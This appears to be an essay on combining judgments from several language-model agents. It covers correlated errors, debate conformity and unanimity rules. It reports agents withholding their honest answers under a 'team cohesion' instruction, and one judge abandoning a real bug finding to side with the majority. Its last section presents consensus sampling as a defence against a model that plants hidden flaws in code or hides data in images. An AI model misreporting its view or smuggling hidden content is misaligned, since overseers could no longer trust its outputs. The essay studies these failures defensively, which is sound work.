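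*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) cites a result by Franz Dietrich that explains why multiplying works. When opinions are about objective chances, multiplying them in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

Applied directly to the dam, however, simple Upco gives a terrible answer. It takes 50 per cent as the neutral point, so it counts each report of 1 per cent as strong evidence of safety, and the combined risk comes to about one in 11 million. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by moving the neutral point to the probability that everyone shared before gathering evidence. For *n* agents, the combined odds are then

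(product of all the agents' odds) ÷ (shared starting odds)ⁿ⁻¹.

The four odds of 1/99 cancel, which leaves E's odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent. The paper describes almost the same situation, in which two people agree on a probability, only one of them then collects evidence, and the other should adopt that person's new figure.

Under the same formula, the majority should outweigh E's warning when enough of its members have inspected the dam independently and reported a low risk. A low estimate from an agent that hasn't inspected the dam only repeats the base rate, so it adds no evidence. If D had also made an independent inspection and reported 90 per cent, the combined risk would be 99.99 per cent. If D had reported 0.1 per cent after that inspection, the combined risk would be about 47 per cent. If all four of the other agents had inspected the dam independently and reported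 0.1 per cent, it would be below 0.1 per cent.

The agents must also avoid counting evidence twice. In another example from the paper, three people put the probability of a claim at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Multiplying their odds gives 0.9. If the second and third have already combined their views before the first hears from them, the first gets about 0.95, because each of their opinions now includes the other's. Language-model agents that have debated for several rounds have also absorbed each other's opinions, so their first answers are easier to combine correctly than their last.

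This all assumes that E is reliable, and even a few faults can make warnings of rare events much less reliable. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 dams are about to fail. A working inspector that detects every failure and raises 11 false alarms is right in about 90 per cent of its warnings. If one inspector in a hundred is broken and always raises the alarm, there would be about 210 warnings, of which 100 would be right. A warning would then mean a risk of about 48 per cent, which is much lower but still well above the 20 per cent threshold. The reduction depends on how often inspectors break, not on how many other agents stayed at home.

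### Aumann's agreement theorem

A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to support making agents agree on facts. He showed that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they start with the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

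John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis later showed how such agents can reach agreement when there are finitely many possibilities. The agents take turns announcing their probabilities, and each updates on what the other's announcement reveals. At the dam, A announces 1 per cent and E announces 90 per cent. A knows that E has inspected the dam, so A moves to 90 per cent. E learns nothing from A and stays at 90 per cent. They agree on 90 per cent rather than the midpoint of 45.5 per cent because they have exchanged information instead of averaging their estimates.

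Even ideal agents can agree without using everything they know. Suppose A reads one gauge and E reads another, each gauge is equally likely to be high or low, and the dam is in danger only if the two readings differ. Each agent puts the risk at 50 per cent whatever its own gauge shows, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate. They agree at 50 per cent, consistent with Aumann's theorem, but sharing their readings would show whether the dam is in danger. In Gao's staffing experiments, groups that shared explanations likewise did far better than groups that shared only estimates. Hidden-profile experiments divide the relevant facts among a group's members to test whether they share them.

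The theorem has no counterpart for goals. Two agents with the same prior and the same evidence must assign the same probability, but a client can still want a release of 20 after learning exactly what the other clients want and why. Even on questions of fact, the exchange depends on honest announcements, which agents with conflicting goals may not make.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for settling questions of fact by majority is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to questions with two possible answers. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, all are equally reliable and they make their errors independently, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to reach the right answer by majority, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right about 90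 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 99 is almost always right.

The dam example shows why independence matters. An agent that says "safe" without looking is right about 99 per cent of the time, which is far better than the theorem requires. But A, B, C and D are all wrong in the same cases, when the dam is about to fail. Adding a thousand more agents like them would not make the majority more accurate, and it would still be wrong every time a warning was needed.

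Partial dependence also limits what a majority can achieve. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), if *N* voters are each right with probability *p* and the average correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of the share of right votes is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*.

The variance of the average vote shrinks to zero as *N* grows if the voters are independent, but levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ* if they are correlated. The effective number of independent votes is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), which never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

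*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models a majority vote in which a hidden factor affects every voter, and derives the accuracy that the majority approaches as more voters are added. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time and the correlation between their hidden scores is 0.5, that limit is about 77 per cent.

### How correlated are language models' errors?

Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

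Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a majority. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the "right" answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed.

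*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent some model gave the right answer and was outvoted. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Some of the outvoted right answers were probably lucky guesses, and the votes don't show which dissenters to believe.

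Sometimes no agent has the right answer. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026, all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.0 to 8.1. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent, so pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models fail together.

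Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities. Combining 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79 per cent. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so mixing models could not cancel that error either. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged.

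### Does mixing different models help?

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

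Two models that each accept 10 per cent of false claims will both accept 1 per cent of them if their errors are independent, 3.3 per cent if the correlation *ρ* is 0.26 and 4.2 per cent if it is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 within families when they used simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairs from different families both accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, and pairs from the same family 9.8 per cent. With another type of classifier, the shared rate was slightly higher between families. A more accurate partner may therefore be a better choice than a less closely related one.

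Other studies found larger benefits. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well their responses compress together. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. In *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), three small models estimated weights and prices from photographs, and their median was more accurate than 68 per cent of the individual guesses. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so their errors partly cancelled. Diversity helps when models err in different directions, but models of different brands may still err in the same direction.

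Correlated errors make a lone dissenter more credible than a count of votes suggests. Suppose nine agents are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and eight agents disagree with the ninth. If their errors are independent, the chance that the dissenter is right is about 1 in 380. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving partly dependent opinions less weight, so that five opinions worth three independent ones would each count as three-fifths. If the nine votes are worth only 2.2 independent ones, as in Kohli's panel, this rough correction raises the dissenter's chance of being right to about 1 in 5. That chance would be higher if the dissenter had inspected something that the other eight had not.

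## Does pressure to agree silence a correct minority?

A correct dissenter can help a group only if it is still dissenting when the group decides. In experiments with language models, dissenters often give up their answer after one round of discussion, whether it is right or wrong. The group's accuracy may barely change, because a majority vote would have overruled them anyway. The larger loss is that nobody can tell from the final vote that the group was divided. Social pressure is only part of the cause, because agents also drop minority answers when someone merely asks them to look again, and some are right to do so.

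### One round of debate

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven language models from seven providers judge whether 600 computer programs were correct. The judges first voted blind. In each of the next three rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts from the round before, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again. Shu checked which programs were correct by running each one through a full set of tests. The table covers the 291 programs that Shu could follow through all four rounds.

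| Round | Unanimous votes | Majority correct | Individual verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 91.8% | – |
| 1 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 0.1% |

Almost all the changes in verdict came in the first round of debate, and they left accuracy nearly unchanged. Debate corrected two wrong majorities and overturned no correct ones. On a slightly larger set of 323 programs, 96.3 per cent of the verdicts that changed in that round moved towards the majority the judge had just seen.

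Debate did make the majority's errors harder to detect. In the blind round, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, and every one of those votes was unanimous. Dissent had been a useful warning, since across all 600 programs the blind majority was right in 65.3 per cent of the votes that split four to three and in 85.5 per cent of the others. An operator who sends only divided votes to a human would have caught many of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

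The table excludes the other 309 programs because at least one judge's reply contained no readable verdict. One model caused most of these failures, and they were much more common on programs that had divided the judges, so the table describes the easier cases. The collapse still occurs without that model, with unanimity among the remaining six judges rising from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent in one round.

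### How much of this is social pressure?

Shu repeated the second vote under three other conditions to find out why the judges had changed their verdicts. The next table covers 280 programs with usable verdicts in every condition. In the blind round, 43.2 per cent of the votes on these programs were unanimous.

| What each judge received before voting again | Unanimous votes | Share of full debate's rise |
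|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| A request to look again, with no peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

About four-fifths of the rise also occurred when the judges took a second look without any peers. The models apparently tend towards the same verdict when they reconsider, and many judges moved to the majority's verdict even when they could not see it. The figure of 96.3 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of conformity than it seems.

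The random verdicts are a better test of whether judges follow the verdicts they see. When the verdicts were random, 89.5 per cent of changes went towards the majority shown. Even this figure probably overstates the effect. Shu made 82 per cent of the random verdicts read "correct", and most of the programs were correct, so a judge fixing its own mistake would often have moved the same way.

Social pressure affects some judges. One judge found a real bug but gave way because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Models also differ greatly in how often they change their verdicts. In the first round of debate, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7 per cent of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini 24.1 per cent and Doubao-Seed-1.6 26.1 per cent.

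*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) examines the moment when an agent changes its answer. Groups of three identical agents debated questions about facts, values and safety. In a comparison condition called reflection, the agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's replies. For each changed answer, the researchers went back to the point before the agent had written any reasoning and made it answer immediately.

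With Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer already matched the eventual new one in 65.4 per cent of the changes made during debate, compared with 22.3 per cent of those made in reflection. The corresponding figures were 52.4 and 35.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5 and 12.6 per cent for Gemma-4-E4B. In many cases, then, reading the other agents' messages was enough to settle the new answer before the agent wrote its reasons. A transcript in which a dissenter explains why it now agrees is therefore poor evidence that the explanation caused the change.

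Reasons, as well as vote counts, can influence agents. Batra and colleagues also split each incoming message into its answer and its reasoning, and the reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of the message's influence with Qwen. But Shu's judges became only 4.3 percentage points more unanimous when they saw reasons with the verdicts. The two studies measured different things, since an argument can shift an agent's preference without changing its vote. Shu's judges also saw only short extracts.

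A stated track record also mattered more than status. All three models gave less weight to a message from a professor with a poor record than to one with no description of its source. That is a sensible way to treat a dissenter if the record is accurate.

The effect on the groups resembled what Shu found. With two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers, and with the third the gain was too small to be conclusive. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after reflection. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

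### A hidden-profile test

In these experiments every agent had the same information, so a dissenter had no special reason to be right. The dam case, when only E has seen the crack, is more like a hidden-profile task, in which the group can find the right answer only by combining facts that its members hold separately. Psychologists introduced these tasks in 1985 to study human groups.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a hiring panel of five agents in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. The evidence consists of favourable findings about the candidates. All findings count equally, and the better candidate is the one with more of them. Every agent reads a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has private notes, which determine what it believes at the start.

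| Agent | Findings for the stronger candidate | Findings for the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 1 shared + 2 private = 3 | 3 shared + 1 private = 4 |
| Informed | 1 shared + 4 private = 5 | 3 shared + 1 private = 4 |

An uninformed agent that counts correctly therefore picks the wrong candidate. With one informed agent and four uninformed ones, the first vote is four to one for the weaker candidate, although all the findings together favour the stronger candidate by 13 to 8. An uninformed agent would change its mind if the others revealed just two more findings for the stronger candidate and none for the weaker.

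After a blind round, the panel had three rounds of discussion. In each one, every agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its private findings. The researchers also asked each agent, in a separate query, for an answer that no other agent would see. They compared the public and private answers to look for withholding, in which an agent states the majority's answer in public but gives a different one in private.

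### The critical withholding rate

Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model to predict when discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and each of these is either right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees the public answers of several others and follows these rules:

1. If most of those answers match its private answer, it states its private answer.
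2. If most of them differ, it states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate. It then adopts that answer privately with probability *a*, the internalisation rate.
3. If it does not withhold, it states its private answer.
4. An agent that has stated its private answer may reconsider it. The chance of this is *ρ* times the share of visible answers that disagree with it, and reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability *r*.

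Suppose nearly everybody is wrong. A correct agent then sees only wrong answers. It withholds and comes to accept the wrong answer with probability *ca*. If it speaks up instead, the disagreement around it may lead it to reconsider and get the answer wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *c*)*ρ*(1 − *r*). But its public dissent also makes some of the wrong agents reconsider, and on average this wins over (1 − *c*)*ρr* of them. The net gain from speaking up is

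(1 − *c*)*ρr* − (1 − *c*)*ρ*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *c*)*γ*, where *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1).

Mansuri and colleagues call *γ* the net correction rate. The correct minority grows if this gain exceeds the loss from conformity, so that (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*. Rearranging gives

*c* < *c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

For example, let *ρ* = 1, *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5. Then *γ* = 0.6 and *c*\* = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.4, the minority gains 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 members for each correct agent and loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it grows. At a rate of 0.7, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so the minority shrinks and the group settles on the wrong answer.

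If agents never internalise what they say, *a* is 0 and *c*\* is 1, so a correct minority can recover at any withholding rate short of complete silence. The group can get stuck on a wrong answer when agents that repeat the majority's answer come to hold it. Conformity does no harm in the model when everyone is already right, as long as *γ* is positive.

The most important assumption is that reconsidering tends to lead to the truth. If *r* is one half or less, *γ* is not positive, and the group cannot recover even when everybody speaks openly. The assumption is reasonable when agents have useful facts to exchange, but it has no meaning when they disagree about goals, because then no answer is the right one.

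### Honesty, cohesion and reasoning

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on 120 hiring tasks under three sets of instructions. In one, they told agents to state their honest answer "even when it contradicts everyone else". In another, they warned agents that contradicting the group would count against them and that "you are evaluated on team cohesion as well as on correctness". The third set included neither instruction. Agents withheld their honest answers least often under the honesty instruction and most often under the cohesion instruction.

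The researchers measured the benefit of discussion as the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the blind vote. The benefit shrank as a group's withholding rate rose relative to its own critical rate, which is what the model predicts. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of tasks, HiddenBench and the medical set MedEInst. The pattern was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents had to combine documents to answer a question.

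To test whether withholding caused the difference, Mansuri and colleagues then controlled the public answers of four models. When they replaced every agent's public answer with that of the visible majority, discussion brought almost no benefit. When they published every agent's private answer instead, the benefit rose only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' private and public answers already matched.

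This result affects how to interpret the withholding rate. Mansuri and colleagues count a case as withholding if an agent's previous private answer opposed the majority and its new public answer agrees with it. That includes agents whose private answer changed in the same round, perhaps because they had learned something. Most cases among the models that reason before answering were of this kind, and the evidence visible to the agent usually favoured the majority. These agents were right to yield given what they had seen, but they reached the wrong conclusion because the decisive findings were still in another agent's private notes.

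Switching reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting, increased the benefit of discussion in all six models the researchers tried it on. It had no consistent effect on withholding, but agents privately adopted the majority's answer no more often than before, and usually less often. When they did change their answers, they were more likely to change to the correct one. Reasoning models also tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that counted against it. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, revealed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, although it made worse use of the evidence it received.

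This experiment does not show that reasoning makes groups worse in general. In this task, an agent that reasons well from a misleading briefing becomes more confident in the wrong candidate, and each agent could send only a recommendation and one finding per round. Groups were far more accurate in Gao's staffing experiments, where strong models could explain their estimates freely. The private answers are also an imperfect measure because they come from a different prompt, and Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that these answers reveal what a model believes.

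### Right answers that the group loses

Another way to look for a silenced minority is to compare the answers a group's agents generate with the group's final answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) define the "oracle gap" as the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer, minus the share on which the group's vote is right. An "oracle" that always recognised the right answer among the agents' answers could close this gap.

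The experiments used groups of ten identical agents over three rounds, with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gap was for Ministral-3-8B on a set of hard arithmetic problems, where at least one agent had the right answer to 53.0 per cent of the problems but the group answered only 20.7 per cent correctly. A single agent answering once did better, at 24.7 per cent. When the ten agents revised their own work without seeing one another's and then voted, they got 48.3 per cent right.

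Correct agents seem to have abandoned their answers more from confusion than from pressure to agree. Agents that held the right answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading their peers' work, but they adopted the most common answer only 26.5 per cent of the time. Agreement was also lower after debate than after separate revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the long prompt full of other agents' calculations disrupted the model's own reasoning.

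Conformity fits the results on multiple-choice science and logic questions better. Llama-3.1-8B agents, for instance, adopted the most common answer 70.2 per cent of the time. At least one agent was right on 69.3 per cent of the questions, but the group was right on only 45.0 per cent. However, agents that revised their work separately scored 47.7 per cent, and the difference between this and the group's score was not statistically significant. Debate therefore did not cause most of the gap between 69.3 and 45.0 per cent.

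The oracle gap also exaggerates how much a group knows, because it counts lucky guesses. Ten agents guessing independently on a question with four options would include the right answer about 94 per cent of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna say the strongest predictor of the gap is how often agents follow the most common answer, but their figures do not support this across all the tests. The gap was largest, at 32.3 points, where agents followed that answer least often, and smallest, at 5.7 points, where they followed it 73.4 per cent of the time, one of the highest rates.

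### When agents are right to yield

If all the agents have the same information and ability, a minority answer is usually less likely to be right than the majority answer. Discussion may then add nothing to a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) supports this mathematically by modelling debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value.

Each agent in the model gives every possible answer a weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. It chooses which answer to give at random, using these beliefs as the probabilities. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

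Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong one a weight of 2, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then sees five answers, including its own, from agents with the same beliefs, and each answer adds 1 to the matching weight. On average, three will be right and two wrong, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the belief stays at 0.6. If four are right, the belief rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. Debate can amplify chance differences in either direction, but on average it does not move the agents towards the truth.

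The theorem applies to an individual agent only if its belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. E, the only inspector at the dam, would not meet this condition. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by tracking a measure of the whole group's belief. But the agents in the model still respond to how many others gave each answer and never learn the reasons for those answers. The argument is strongest for debates in which no agent has private evidence, and much weaker for hidden-profile tasks.

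In their experiments, five agents answered seven kinds of question. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the agents' first answers scored 76.9 per cent on average, against 73.8 per cent for the best form of debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 per cent. Much of the gap with Qwen came from simple arithmetic, on which voting scored 99 per cent and that form of debate scored 76 per cent. Debate scored slightly higher on medicine, formal logic and common sense.

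Choi and colleagues then tested changes to the rules. In one version, any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised the Qwen agents' average accuracy after five rounds of debate from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent. Protecting correct agents would therefore be very valuable, but this version also preserves lucky guesses and requires somebody who already knows the answers.

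The other two versions need no answer key, and both favour the majority. In the first, agents that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers. In the second, every agent had a 30 per cent chance of adopting the majority's answer. Accuracy after five rounds rose to 75.2 per cent under the first rule and 75.8 per cent under the second. More conformity helped here because the majority was more reliable than a typical agent's revision. Voting without debate was still slightly more accurate.

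Following the majority can protect a group as well as mislead it. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that most models resisted one or two misleading peers out of five, but their accuracy collapsed once three were misleading.

Discussion can also correct a wrong majority when it brings out new facts. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, groups recovered from a wrong first vote more often than the model predicted, and they did so when agents shared private clues. The model can't account for this because its agents exchange only answers. On MuSiQue, it predicted no recovery, but discussion still made the groups more accurate.

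### When the starting majority decides

Conformity can also keep a group at a position that most of its members would not choose from a neutral start. In the earlier experiments on majority-following, agents chose between meaningless labels. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of real opinions and nine language models. The procedure was otherwise the same, but the chance of choosing the first opinion now depended on two things:

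*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

As before, *m* is the first opinion's lead and *β* is the strength of majority-following. The new term, *h*, is the model's own leaning and is positive if it favours the first opinion.

Suppose *β* = 2 and the leaning is *h* = 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the favoured opinion about 60 per cent of the time. If 45 of 50 agents hold the other opinion, that chance falls to about 6 per cent, so the majority sustains itself. With a leaning of *h* = 0.4, the chance against the same majority is about 17 per cent, which is enough for the favoured opinion to gain ground until it wins. At *β* = 2, the leaning must exceed about 0.27 for the favoured opinion to overcome such a majority.

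On one question about gender, groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B moved towards "gender self-identification" from an even split, but when 90 per cent of them started with "biological sex classification", virtually every run stayed there. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the groups always ended up favouring renewables. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that a majority holding the opinion the model did not favour could persist on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

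Temporary pressure can have the same effect. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the position those agents had pushed it to. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes "misaligned", meaning only that a group has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, whether or not that choice is true or good. If the agents' shared leaning is mistaken, conformity could just as easily preserve a correct majority. The agents also exchanged no reasons and had no clients. For agents that do have clients, the main lesson is that whoever sets the initial majority may also determine the final one.

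### Remedies within discussion

The simplest remedy is to check the agents' answers before they see one another's. Shu tested this by running only a fifth of the checks for each program, so the testing could miss bugs. The test result replaced each judge's vote in turn, with 2,037 substitutions per round. These changed the majority's decision eight times in the blind round, always for the better, and never in the later rounds.

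The benefit was small even in the blind round, since the eight changes involved only two programs. Substituting a single vote can change the result only when seven judges split four to three, and they split that closely on few of the 291 programs. Recording the blind votes may be more useful than the extra ballot, because they show which decisions need a closer look. Shu advises recording them before any second vote, since reconsidering without peers also removes most of the disagreement. A stronger check could overturn a majority of any size, including a correct one.

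Honesty instructions are easy to add, and in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments they reduced withholding and increased the benefit of discussion. They work best for a model like GPT-4o-mini, whose public answers differed from its private ones, and help much less with agents that have already adopted the majority's answer. Even an honest recommendation may not be enough if the agent doesn't share the evidence behind it.

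Designers can also require agents to give a reason before they change their answers. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, tried this on medical questions. Each agent had to make a specific claim, support it with a medical fact, and say whether it agreed with particular claims by the others. An agent could switch answers only if another agent offered a more compelling fact or it found an error in its own reasoning.

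Wang and Yang measured how similar the reasoning was among agents that gave the same answer. On one set of questions, ordinary debate slightly lowered the similarity score, from 0.801 to 0.787. Under the new rules, debate raised it from 0.835 to 0.912. In their example of what ordinary agreement can hide, three agents recommend the same drug for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how it works.

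These scores measure whether the agents' reasons match, not whether their answers are right. Agents can share a mistaken reason, and two separate good reasons for an answer may be better evidence than one reason repeated. The rule does address the right problem, since agents may no longer give way just because they are outvoted. But we can't tell from similarity scores whether it stops more correct dissenters from giving way.

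The last remedy is to control which peers each agent reads. Just reducing the number of peers does little. When Bertalanič and Fortuna cut it from nine to two, the rate at which Qwen agents adopted the most common answer on the arithmetic problems fell only from 73.4 to 69.4 per cent. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, instead trained a controller called DEAR to choose which peers each agent reads in each round. It bases the choice on how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, and a second component adjusts how random each agent's output is. The table gives average results with Qwen3-8B and uses tokens to measure how much text the models processed.

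| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | Tokens per task | Accuracy, other questions | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Most common of 16 answers from one agent | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

DEAR also beat ordinary debate with stronger models. On three sets of mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6 per cent with DEAR and 49.3 per cent without it. Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, and removing the selection of peers reduced accuracy most, particularly on complex problems. This is the best evidence so far that a better-designed discussion can clearly outperform a vote.

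Wu and colleagues report only final accuracy, so their results don't show how often DEAR saved a correct minority. They also trained the controller on questions with known answers, rewarding it whenever the group ended up right. If the agents represent clients who want different things, no such reward exists, and a controller that decides whose messages the others read would be deciding which clients' interests the group considers.

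## Should agents have to agree before they act?

If a group can act only when all its agents agree, it is less likely to do something harmful but more likely to do nothing when it needs to act. The requirement therefore works best where doing nothing is safe. It can also change how agents vote, and agents may agree for reasons that contradict each other. Other rules let a group act while some agents still object, but each can lead to its own errors.

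### The case for a veto

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic argument for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). If a decision needs everyone's consent, nobody can impose a loss on anyone else, because the loser would refuse. At the dam, E could veto a release that would ruin its client, which A, B and C could impose under majority rule.

Buchanan and Tullock also counted the cost of reaching a decision, which rises steeply as a group approaches unanimity because the last member to agree can demand large concessions. They recommended the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs, which means reserving unanimity for decisions that could seriously harm people.

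Requiring agreement can also protect a group whose agents all want the same thing. Suppose each of three agents approves one harmful action in ten. If their errors are independent, all three approve only one in a thousand. Language models share many of their errors, so the real figure would be higher, though it could not exceed one in ten.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) turns this second argument into an algorithm with a guarantee. It addresses dangers that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a flaw planted in a long program. The algorithm compares how likely each model was to produce the output, because a model that plants a flaw gives its flawed program a much higher probability than honest models do.

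There are *k* models, and the designer assumes that at least *s* of them are safe without knowing which. The designer also sets a maximum number of attempts, *R*. In each attempt, the algorithm

1. picks a model at random and has it produce an output,
2. finds the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that output, and
3. releases the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest figures divided by the average of all *k*.

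If *R* attempts fail, the algorithm abstains.

Suppose three models write control software for the dam's gates. Models 1 and 2 are safe, and model 3 always writes a program with a hidden flaw. The figures below are for *s* = 2.

| Program | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound program 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 60% |
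| Sound program 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 60% |
| Flawed program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |

Picking a model at random would release the flawed program a third of the time, but consensus sampling never releases it. Each attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so with five attempts the algorithm abstains in about 8 per cent of runs.

The chance of releasing an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In a single attempt, the chance of producing and releasing a particular output is the average of all *k* probabilities multiplied by the ratio in step 3, which equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities. This can't be more than the average for the *s* safest models. Adding up these chances over all unsafe outputs gives at most those models' average risk, and making *R* attempts multiplies it by at most *R*. If the safest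 models produce something unsafe once in 10,000 times and *R* is 5, the limit is one in 2,000. The guarantee holds whatever the other models do and however one defines "unsafe".

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images from two ordinary sources and a third that hid a 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, it never released an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. However, the attack was deliberately simple, and zero failures in 30 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12 per cent.

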